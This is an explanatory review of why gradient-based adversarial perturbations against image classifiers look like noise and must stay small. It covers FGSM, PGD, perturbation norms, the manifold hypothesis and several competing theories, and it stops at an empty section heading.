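# Why adversarial perturbations built from loss gradients are not natural images, and why they must be small

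## Loss gradients, perturbation budgets and natural images

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". In 2013 the research groups of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found that a change too faint for a person to notice can switch the label, often with high confidence in the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and the change an adversarial perturbation, so long as the true label stays the same. The standard way to find one is to work out whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error, then shift all the pixels at once in the directions that increase it. The resulting pattern looks like television static. It is invisible in the photograph when weak, but as it gets stronger it covers the photograph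 with noise that no camera would record.

### An image as a point

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Listed in order, these numbers are the coordinates of a single point in a space with one dimension per number. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images that researchers use as a test bed, are 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. The usual image size for ImageNet, a much larger collection, is 224 by 224, which gives 150,528. Every possible array of pixel values is a point in this space, even if it doesn't depict anything.

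The classifier assigns a probability to each label for each image. The loss, L, is a single number that measures how far those probabilities are from the right answer. The most common version, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true label. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half, and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

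The loss gradient, ∇L, is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value alone increases. Because the list has one entry per pixel value, it also defines a direction in pixel space, the one in which the loss increases fastest. Backpropagation, the procedure used to find gradients during training, also finds this one with little computation.

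### One step, or many small ones

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method. Compute the gradient at the image, using the correct label. Throw away the size of each entry and keep only its sign, +1 or −1. Multiply by a small number ε and add the result to the image:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

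For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly δ · ∇L, the sum over all pixel values of the change times the derivative. If no value may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when each value moves by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues switched a network's label for an ImageNet image with a change the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

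Small changes to each pixel can have a large combined effect because an image has so many pixels. Take a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the weights have average magnitude m and there are n pixel values, the sign perturbation shifts the score by εmn. With n = 150,528 and ε = 1/255, that is about 590 times the average weight magnitude. Random changes of ±ε would mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by only one or two times a typical weight.

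Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, makes the fair objection that the score a perturbation must overcome also grows with the number of pixels, so the growth of εmn proves less than it seems to. His further claim that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples at all conflicts with a measurement by Goodfellow and colleagues. Their linear model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, but its error rose to 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is noticeable, though people still read such digits without difficulty.

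The calculation behind the sign step treats the loss as linear, but real networks are not. A network built from the usual components is piecewise linear, with a great many pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from an image to its sign-perturbed version crosses many of these pieces, and tends to cross more than lines in random directions do. The gradient computed at the original image may therefore no longer match the gradient at the end of the step.

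Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
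3. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, clip it back to ε. Implementations usually clip to the valid brightness range as well.
4. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

With Π for the clipping, each step is x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x))). The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Seven unclipped steps could change a pixel value by 14, but clipping limits the change to 8. Researchers call a perturbation large or small according to this total change, not the step size. Repeating the step makes the attack stronger. A CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after one sign step, 50.0% after seven small steps and 45.8% after twenty.

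They also restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at nearly the same loss, but the angles between the resulting perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the overall correlation with that gradient weakened as the budget grew. Conclusions about the gradient at the original image are therefore most likely to hold for these perturbations when the budget is small.

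### Measuring the size of a change

The budget ε is the maximum size of the perturbation the attacker may use. It means little without a norm, which is a rule for measuring the length of a list of numbers. Two norms are common. The L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

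The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Changing every value in an ImageNet picture by 1/255 gives an L∞ norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Switching one value from black to white gives 1 in both norms. The sign step suits the L∞ norm because it changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. For the L2 norm, the best small step follows the gradient, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes computing it by dividing the gradient by its L2 norm and multiplying by ε.

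The unit 1/255 comes from storing pictures with eight bits per value, which allows 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Most papers rescale this range to 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255, or about 0.004, and the budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 becomes 8/255. Typical L∞ budgets for colour photographs are a few levels.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) warns that a larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect. The budget is a proxy for whether two pictures look alike, a judgement nobody has reduced to a formula. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed changes to capture that judgement and called for more comprehensive notions of it. The proxy fails when ε is very large, because an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than half the range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle.

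### Natural images fill almost none of the space

There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible CIFAR-sized arrays, a number with about 7,400 digits, and one picked at random will look like static. Dube gives a counting argument for why photographs become rarer at higher resolution. Doubling the height and width of a greyscale image gives each original pixel three new neighbours, which could take 256³ combinations of values. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble one another, so only a fraction of those combinations are plausible. The plausible share of all possible images is multiplied by that fraction once for every original pixel, and with thousands of pixels it falls to practically nothing.

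The resemblance between neighbouring pixels shows up in an image's power spectrum. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes of brightness across the whole frame to fine alternation from one pixel to the next, and the power spectrum records how strong each spatial frequency is. In natural scenes, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, so a pattern twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* explains this as scale invariance, meaning that similar structure appears as one zooms in or out.

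The exponent is approximate. *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art* (Koch, Denzler and Redies, 2010) reports an average slope of −2.03 for 208 photographs of natural scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The average is −2.75 for photographs of objects and −3.54 for photographs of faces. Static has equal power at every frequency, so its slope is zero.

Sign-gradient perturbations resemble static in this respect. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, compared the squared differences between neighbouring pixels with the overall brightness of a picture. One sign step at 16/255 multiplied this ratio by four to five, and projected gradient descent roughly doubled it. A smooth wave of the same amplitude left it within 1% of its clean value. The test covered one photograph of peppers and one network, so the exact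 figures are weak evidence about other images and networks. The sign operation causes part of the increase because it changes every pixel by the full ε, even where the gradient is small.

Another regularity appears in principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection of images varies most. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance, and 216 account for 95%. This is hardly independent of the evidence from the spectrum, because the leading directions are mostly the low-frequency waves that hold most of the power.

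### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does to someone standing on it. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images lie on or near such a shape, with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space around it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the hypothesis controversial and repeat two arguments for it from a well-known textbook. The first is that random pixels almost never form a picture, so images are highly concentrated in pixel space. The second is that small changes in contrast or brightness turn any natural image into another natural image close to it. *The Manifold Perspective on Representation Learning*, a draft textbook chapter, gives another example of such a change, shifting the whole picture a tenth of a pixel to the left.

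Spectra and principal components support the claim that natural images are concentrated in a small part of pixel space, but they do not establish the shape of that part. Random textures with a 1/f² spectrum are easy to produce and show no scene, because the spectrum measures how strong the waves are but not how they line up to form edges.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which images vary, test the hypothesis more directly. Doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a sheet. The number grows faster still in higher dimensions, so its growth can be used to estimate the dimension. With a method of this kind, Pope and colleagues estimated 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. They checked the method on pictures from an image generator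 with only ten free inputs and got estimates near ten.

Other estimators give different results. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight of them on images of the handwritten digit 1. Seven gave between 8 and 15 dimensions and one gave 85. On photographs of a sculpted face that vary in only three known ways, the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26. All of these estimates are far below the number of pixels, but they vary too much for any particular one to deserve much trust.

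### Along the sheet and off it

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes a cube in which every point is a possible image. All the natural images lie on a thin, level sheet of paper halfway up the cube. A point can move along the sheet in any tangent direction and stay on the paper. Moving straight up or down, which is the normal direction, takes it off the paper immediately.

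Real manifolds curve, so a straight move in a tangent direction stays on the sheet only for a short distance. The cube also understates the proportion of normal directions, since its sheet has two tangent directions and one normal direction. If ImageNet's manifold has 43 dimensions, it has 43 tangent directions and 150,485 normal directions. The number of normal directions is called the codimension.

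Any perturbation is the sum of an on-manifold component, in the tangent directions, and an off-manifold component, in the normal directions. Its squared L2 length is the sum of their squared L2 lengths. Melamed and colleagues point out that a purely off-manifold change of label is undesirable because, when the data lie on a flat sheet, moving off the sheet takes the image further from every real example of every class, and so does not make a cat more like a dog.

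Nobody has an exact description of this manifold. Shamir and colleagues approximate it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code, and they say they do not fully understand the manifold's global structure. Their codes are typically ten to a hundred times shorter than the list of pixel values, whereas estimates for ImageNet by Pope and colleagues imply a manifold dimension several thousand times smaller than the length of that list. Two experiments that approximate the manifold differently may therefore split the same perturbation differently. There may also be more than one manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found different intrinsic dimensions for different classes of image, which fits several separate manifolds better than a single one.

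### Two meanings of "realistic"

Papers on adversarial images often call a perturbed image realistic or natural without specifying whether it lies near the set of natural images or looks unchanged to a person comparing it with the original. An image can have one property without the other. If the original is a photograph of a cat, a photograph of a different cat is natural but looks different from the original, while adding faint static moves the original off the set of natural images without visibly changing it.

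Researchers in image compression and restoration have long distinguished how natural an image looks (perceptual quality) from how far it is from the original (distortion). *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) describes a decoder that ignores its input and outputs random natural images, which gives perfect perceptual quality but terrible distortion. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) shows that keeping a restored image close to the original does not in general make it look natural, whatever the measure of closeness. The conflict is milder for measures that capture similarity of content, which pixel norms do poorly. For example, shifting a sharp photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a change with a large L2 norm, although hardly anyone would notice it.

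Naturalness is also the harder of the two to measure. The usual method, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) follows, compares the distribution of a batch of output images with that of real ones. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) notes that on this definition it makes no sense to call a single image realistic, yet people judge images one at a time. Scoring a single image by its probability doesn't solve the problem, since *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) argues that high probability in some feature space is neither necessary nor sufficient for realism. Distance from an approximate manifold is therefore a convenient substitute for the naturalness of a single adversarial image, but it inherits the faults of the approximation.

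The loss gradient is the direction that increases a classifier's loss fastest, and it points mostly off the manifold of natural images. A tiny perturbation in that direction can be imperceptible, but a larger one looks like noise. A large change that still yields a natural image has to move along the manifold, which may change what the image shows.

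## Theory: why gradients point away from natural images

Almost every direction in pixel space leads away from natural images, because normal directions vastly outnumber tangent ones. A loss gradient that is nearly perpendicular to the manifold may therefore be no more unusual than a random direction. We can learn about neural networks from the gradient's angle to the manifold only by comparing it with the angle for a random direction.

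### The random baseline

Shamir and colleagues calculate how much of a random vector lies along a manifold with k tangent directions. The vector consists of n independent Gaussian numbers and is equally likely to point in any direction, so they can rotate the coordinates until the first k span the tangent space. Each coordinate contributes 1/n of the squared length on average. The on-manifold component therefore has k/n of the squared length, or about √(k/n) of the length.

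For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of k is 26. The on-manifold component is then about 9% of the vector's length, and the vector makes an angle of 85 degrees with the tangent space. For ImageNet, with k = 43, the figures are 1.7% and 89 degrees. The autoencoder that Shamir and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has a code of 128 numbers, and setting k = 128 gives 20% and 78 degrees.

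The choice of k, the manifold's dimension, can reverse a conclusion. For example, a CIFAR-10 gradient measured at 80 degrees to the manifold is closer to it than a random vector would be when k is 26, but further from it than a random vector would be when k is 128.

The baseline explains why a large step along the gradient produces noise, because a direction with only 2% of its length along the manifold soon leaves the natural images. It doesn't explain why the label changes, since a random perturbation leaves the natural images just as fast and usually has little effect on the label. A theory of adversarial perturbations has to explain why the classifier's output changes so steeply in some directions perpendicular to the manifold. It should also predict whether training makes the gradient point further from the manifold than a random direction does, or closer to it.

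### Weights that training never touches

Training computes the loss only at the training images. If all of them lie on the manifold, two classifiers that agree there have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

Suppose the top-left pixel is black, with value 0, in every training picture. A linear classifier multiplies this pixel by a weight, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight has the pixel's value as a factor. The derivative is therefore always zero, and the weight keeps the random value it had before training. The weight has no effect on normal pictures because it multiplies zero, but an attacker who brightens the pixel changes the score by the added brightness times the weight. One such weight hardly matters, but an attacker can make the effects of thousands of them add up.

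Melamed and colleagues turn this argument into theorems for a small neural network. Their data lie exactly on a flat subspace of the d-dimensional pixel space, with codimension ℓ. The network has m hidden neurons and computes

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

where wᵢ is the list of weights from the pixels to neuron i, and uᵢ is the weight from that neuron to the output. The sign of N(x) is the predicted label, +1 or −1. Each entry of wᵢ starts as a Gaussian random number with variance 1/d. Each uᵢ is +1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed, so training changes only the first layer.

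For each training image x, gradient descent changes wᵢ by a multiple of x, or not at all if the neuron is inactive (wᵢ · x is negative). Since x has no component in the normal directions, the change has none either. The normal part of every wᵢ therefore keeps its initial random value throughout training.

The same weights determine how the output responds to the pixels. The gradient of N at an image is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, and the loss gradient is a multiple of it. Its normal part is therefore a sum of random vectors that training never changed. Melamed and colleagues prove that the length of this normal part is at least

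√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the initial weights. Here k is the number of active neurons, not the dimension of the manifold. The formula comes from adding variances. Each normal coordinate of the sum has variance k/(md), and there are ℓ such coordinates, so the expected squared length is kℓ/(md). The factor of 2 leaves room for chance variation.

CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 dimensions, and 98 directions hold 90% of their variance. If we treat those directions as the subspace, ℓ = 3,072 − 98 = 2,974. With half the neurons active, the bound is 0.49, and the probability of falling below it is less than 10⁻⁸⁰. A subspace with half as many dimensions as pixel space would still give 0.35, so the exact dimension matters little. The calculation ignores the other 10% of the variance, though, and that variance lets training adjust weights that the theorem treats as frozen.

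Before training, the part of the gradient normal to the manifold has about √(ℓ/d) of the gradient's length, the same share as in a random vector. Training can change only the tangent part. If learning the labels lengthens that part, as one would expect, the gradient ends up more closely aligned with the manifold than a random vector is. The theorem therefore does not show that the gradient is unusually perpendicular to the manifold.

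Something similar happens inside deeper networks. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) points out that gradient descent changes a layer's weights only by combinations of its input activations. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the derivatives with respect to a layer's activations came to align with the main directions in which those activations vary. This result concerns hidden activations rather than images, so it is indirect evidence about pixel gradients, but it counts against the idea that training generally pushes gradients off the data.

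### From a steep slope to a changed label

A steep slope at an image doesn't guarantee that a nearby image gets a different label, because the slope may flatten before the label changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation directly and prove that it changes the label.

To perturb an image with label +1, we add up the normal parts of the weight vectors of all the neurons with negative output weight, subtract those of the neurons with positive output weight, and scale the result. Adding this perturbation to the image raises the input to each neuron with negative output weight and lowers the input to each neuron with positive output weight, because a long random vector overlaps with itself far more than with the others. With enough scaling, the output changes sign.

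The direction is the same for every image on the subspace, apart from a reversal for images with label −1. Only the length depends on the image, and it is at most

8√2 · N(x) · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where N(x) stands for the size of the output and k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight opposes the current label. If these make up a quarter of all neurons, the bound at CIFAR-10 size is about 46 times the output. An image whose pixel values have a typical size of 1 has length √3,072, or about 55. So even for an output of 1, the theorem only guarantees a perturbation nearly as long as the image. Its value lies in the scaling. As the number of pixels grows, the image's length grows as √d, while the bound on the perturbation stays the same for a given output and given proportions of active neurons and normal directions.

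The perturbation constructed in the proof uses all the neurons, so it differs from the gradient, which adds up only the active ones. Without the inactive neurons, the proof could not rule out that they switch on and cancel the effect. The two theorems show that the gradient has a large off-manifold component and that some off-manifold perturbation changes the label, but they do not show that following the gradient changes it.

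The second theorem also needs very few neurons compared with the number of pixels:

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d)

With the natural logarithm and d = 3,072, a network with eight hidden neurons needs at least 2,731 normal directions (ℓ). The 98-dimensional subspace has 2,974, so it meets the condition. Nine neurons would need 3,181, more than the total number of dimensions. At ImageNet size the limit is about 200 neurons, and real networks are far wider. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and the gradient bound does not depend on it.

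Assuming flatness is a more serious restriction. On a flat subspace, a direction normal at one image is normal at every image, so the weights in that direction never change. On a curved manifold, a direction may be normal at one image and tangent at another, so training on the second image changes weights that affect the first. A strongly curved manifold can extend into every dimension of pixel space and leave no weights unchanged. Melamed and colleagues state the curved case as an open problem.

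### Shrinking the leftover weights

If leftover weights cause the sensitivity, making them smaller should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues also prove this. When the initial weights have standard deviation β, the normal part of the gradient is, with high probability, at most β√(2kℓ/m), so the limit shrinks in proportion to β. Reducing β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) lowers the limit to 1/√d, about 0.018 for CIFAR-10. By their rough estimate, a perturbation would then have to be about as long as the image itself.

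Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, acts more slowly. Each training step multiplies the normal weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength, and the data does not offset this shrinkage. After T steps, the normal weights have been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T.

This factor varies a lot. Shamir and colleagues trained a classifier on 60,000 handwritten digits with a step size of η = 0.01 and a penalty of λ = 0.0001, in batches of 200 for 40 passes through the data. Those 12,000 steps would shrink frozen weights by only about 1%. A step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005 over 80,000 steps would shrink them by 98%. Image classifiers trained with decay of roughly that strength are still easy to fool, so leftover weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

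### Boundary tilting

In an older theory, the cause is weights that training did change. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first dispute that linearity and high dimension are enough to cause adversarial examples. Like Dube, they argue that extra pixels alone do not make a classifier easier to fool. They tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, and the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked no fainter on the larger images.

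They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In every image the left half is random noise, while the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so its gradient points straight from one class to the other. Following the gradient from an image with a black right half turns that half grey and then white, which produces a genuine member of the other class.

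Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples become a problem when the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, tilts away from that of the nearest centroid classifier. This classifier compares an image with the average image of each class and picks the closer one, so its weight vector points from one average to the other. They measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between this vector and the weight vector of the classifier being studied. At 0 degrees the examples are as weak as possible, and as the angle approaches 90 degrees, the boundary comes arbitrarily close to the images.

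A classifier's boundary can tilt far with little effect on accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the images hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin calculate an example with Gaussian data whose variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, but reduces the typical distance from an image to the boundary to about 16% of the original. Tilting it to 89 degrees would change 1.8% of the labels and reduce the distance to under 2% of the original. The gradient of a linear classifier is perpendicular to its boundary, so at 81 degrees the gradient points almost entirely along the direction in which the images hardly vary.

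Tanay and Griffin attribute the boundary's tilt to overfitting during training. A few training images may differ from the rest of their class mainly in low-variance directions, and a classifier free to use large weights can exploit those differences to classify them correctly. In their experiments with support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, adversarial strength depended directly on the level of regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small. With a very strong penalty, the classifier approached the nearest centroid classifier.

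Boundary tilting therefore implies that weight penalties should help, as Melamed and colleagues argue, but for a different reason. A support vector machine has no random starting weights. Its weight vector is a combination of differences between training images, so it is exactly zero in any direction in which the images do not vary. Tilting requires a small amount of variance, while weights can stay frozen in directions without any. Real images have many directions of small variance, so both mechanisms could operate in the same network.

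The theory's mathematics covers only flat boundaries between two classes, so it is weakest for deep networks, where it matters most. Tanay and Griffin stress that the perturbations look different in the two cases. Those that fool a linear digit classifier resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, while those that fool a deep network on ImageNet look like fine-grained noise.

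### Too much space to cover

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) examines how large a region a robust classifier must classify correctly. To resist every perturbation up to length ε, the classifier must be correct at all points within ε of the image manifold. These points form a tube with as many dimensions as pixel space, even if the manifold itself has only 26.

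A training method may guarantee the right label only within a ball of radius ε around each training image. If a natural image lies a short distance s along a flat manifold from the nearest training image, moving it by ε perpendicular to the manifold puts it √(ε² + s²) from that training image, by Pythagoras, which is just outside the ball. The points within ε of the manifold form a tube. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume lies near its outer edge, so the balls miss nearly all of it.

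Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for a fixed number of training images, the share of the tube inside the balls shrinks towards zero roughly as

(2π/c)^(D/2)

where D is the manifold's dimension and c its codimension. They also work out a flat patch with training images on a regular grid, dense enough for the balls to cover every point of the patch itself. With 26 dimensions inside the 3,072 of CIFAR-10, their formula gives less than one part in 10²⁴ of the surrounding tube. Such a method could classify every natural image correctly and still guarantee nothing about almost all the points nearby.

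Even without the guarantee, a classifier that changes smoothly might well label the moved image in the example correctly, since the image is barely outside the ball. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give the example of the nearest neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. Moving off a flat manifold adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training image on it, so the closest one stays the closest. Only images of another class that lie off to that side can change the label. They also prove that, for two parallel flat patches, the ball-based method needs at least 2^(D/2) times as many training images as nearest neighbour for the same robustness. With D = 26, that is a factor of 8,192.

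High codimension thus gives a classifier more places to make errors, but the learning method determines whether it does. The theory also explains little about the gradient, because it measures how much space is left uncontrolled, not how steeply the output changes there.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, explain why errors lie close to data points without relying on codimension. For a simple synthetic dataset, they prove an upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error that depends on the classifier's error rate and holds for any model. Even a small error rate forces errors to lie close to most points. As Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe it, the data were two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and the errors lay on the spheres. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, so there is only one normal direction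 at each point. This setting can show why errors are close, but not why perturbations of photographs look like noise. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell add that adversarial examples can exist even when a classifier labels the whole manifold correctly, so errors on the manifold cannot account for all of them.

### Clinging and dimpling

Shamir and colleagues make the strongest claim about training. They propose, in their dimpled manifold model, that training creates steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold because these slopes make the labels easier to fit.

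Suppose the sheet of paper inside a cube has training images of two classes scattered over it. Before training, the decision boundary might pass well above some region of the sheet. Every image in that region then gets the same label, which is wrong for one of the classes. Training pulls the boundary down towards the misclassified images and has little effect near the others. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pulls it up in the same way. Because the pull is mostly towards the sheet, the boundary soon lies close to it. The boundary then bends slightly to pass below the images of one class and above those of the other, and these shallow bends are the dimples.

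The dimples can be shallow if the network's score changes steeply with distance from the boundary. Suppose the score must reach 5 at a training image. If it rises by 50 per unit of distance, the boundary can pass 0.1 units from the image. If it rises by only 5 per unit, the boundary has to pass a full unit away and bend much more sharply between neighbouring images of opposite classes. The steeper slope therefore also allows an attacker to cross the boundary with a smaller perturbation.

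This would explain why boundaries are close to images in networks of very different designs, since the boundaries all follow the same manifold. It would also explain why perturbations look like noise. If the nearest boundary lies directly above or below a picture of a cat, the shortest path across it does not lead toward pictures of the other class. Shamir and colleagues compare such a perturbation to a random vector that is perpendicular to the direction of the other class and has only tiny entries, around 1/√n.

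Their examples only partly fit that comparison. In their examples with an L2 budget, the perturbations concentrate around the object and its edges, unlike a random vector. With an L∞ budget, the noise covers the whole picture, but they attribute this to the sign operation. The off-manifold direction of a real perturbation evidently has some structure related to the picture.

The argument for clinging is intuitive, not a proof. Shamir and colleagues tested it by tracking the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary during the training of a ResNet-50, a standard deep network. The distance dropped quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further, which is consistent with two phases. But they also note that the distance was already small before training began. In high dimensions, even an untrained network's boundary lies close to the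 images.

### Networks that have never seen an image

That observation leads to a theory with no manifold in it. A network with entirely random weights already has small adversarial perturbations.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with d random weights of typical size s. For an image of length R, the score is a sum of random terms, typically of size sR. The slope of the score is the length of the weight vector, about s√d. Dividing the score by the slope gives the distance to the boundary, about R/√d. For CIFAR-10 this is 1.8% of the image's length, and for ImageNet about 0.26%. The distance is small because the attacker's perturbation makes the effects of all the weights add up, while in the original score they mostly cancel.

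*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) traces how mathematicians extended this to neural networks. A 2020 proof covered fully connected networks whose layers narrow from input to output, and later work removed that condition. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are harder to analyse because they apply the same weights at every position. A 2025 proof showed that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, but its bound on their distance from the original input was larger than necessary, and the proof gave no way to find them.

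Daniely and Mehalel close both gaps. They prove that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step of constant length changes the sign of a random convolutional network's output. For inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero, the step is of order R/√d, as in the linear case. The reasoning, in a simplified version that follows the gradient continuously, has three steps:

1. The output at the starting image is at most some constant a.
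2. The slope there is at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so the slope stays above 2C/3.

Travelling the full 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than the a needed to reverse its sign.

The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness requirement excludes max(0, ·), the activation function in most image classifiers, but not smooth versions of it. Unlike the second theorem of Melamed and colleagues, the proof shows that following the gradient produces an adversarial perturbation.

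The random-network argument still applies to part of a trained network. In the setting Melamed and colleagues study, the first layer's weights remain random after training in the directions normal to the data manifold, so the argument holds in exactly those directions. This partly resolves their own objection to the earlier proofs, which is that networks in use are trained and the properties of random weights may not survive training. The manifold determines where the randomness survives, but it is not the original source of the sensitivity.

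### Telling the theories apart

The theories overlap, so evidence for one often supports another. They differ most on the angle of the gradient and on the effect of the initial weights. Some entries below are inferences from the papers' arguments, not predictions the papers state.

| Theory | Source of the sensitivity | Gradient compared with a random direction | Would smaller initial weights help? |
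|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights (Melamed and colleagues) | Random weights that training never changes | About as perpendicular, or less so | Yes |
| Boundary tilting (Tanay and Griffin) | Overfitting in directions of low variance | More perpendicular when the tilt is large | No |
| Codimension (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell) | More space near the data than training can cover | No prediction | No prediction |
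| Dimpled manifold (Shamir and colleagues) | Steep slopes that make labels easier to fit | More perpendicular | Not much |
| Random networks (Daniely and Mehalel) | Many small random effects added together | About the same | No, if output and slope shrink together |

The evidence on these two points is mixed. Melamed and colleagues found that smaller initial weights made three-layer networks harder to fool with off-manifold perturbations. The autoencoder measurements by Shamir and colleagues are above the random baseline for some datasets and below it for others.

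In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied the shape of the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, then in one perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction, and the boundary usually stayed close in random directions between the ones they had found. For a standard network, the perturbation in the fiftieth direction was still hard to see.

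Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial examples occupy large connected regions. This is difficult to reconcile with the earliest explanation, that adversarial examples occupy tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely through pixel space. Tanay and Griffin attribute that explanation to Szegedy and colleagues.

The flat boundaries used in the mathematics of boundary tilting do not fit the evidence either. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so nine boundaries separate an image's class from the others. If all nine were flat, an ideal search could reach them in at most nine mutually perpendicular directions, since any further direction would run parallel to them all. A boundary that stays close in 50 directions must curve, and Paiton and colleagues measured curvature both towards and away from the image at every boundary point they examined.

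The 50 directions also cannot all lie along a 26-dimensional manifold. At least 48% of their combined squared length must be off it, but the figure would be 99% for random directions, so this doesn't show a preference for the normal directions. Across networks, the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or accuracy did, and adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it. Codimension alone cannot explain this difference, because it is the same for every network trained on the same images.

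## Theory: why the perturbation has to be small

The rule that adversarial perturbations are small rests on two claims, that a small change is enough to fool the classifier and that a larger one would no longer look realistic. Either can hold without the other. If a network were made a hundred times less sensitive without changing the directions of its gradients, tiny perturbations would stop working, but large ones would look just as noisy as before. In Tanay and Griffin's toy problem, where half of each image is noise and the other half is black or white, a large perturbation produces a genuine image of the other class, so it does not have to be small to look realistic.

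### The distance to the decision boundary

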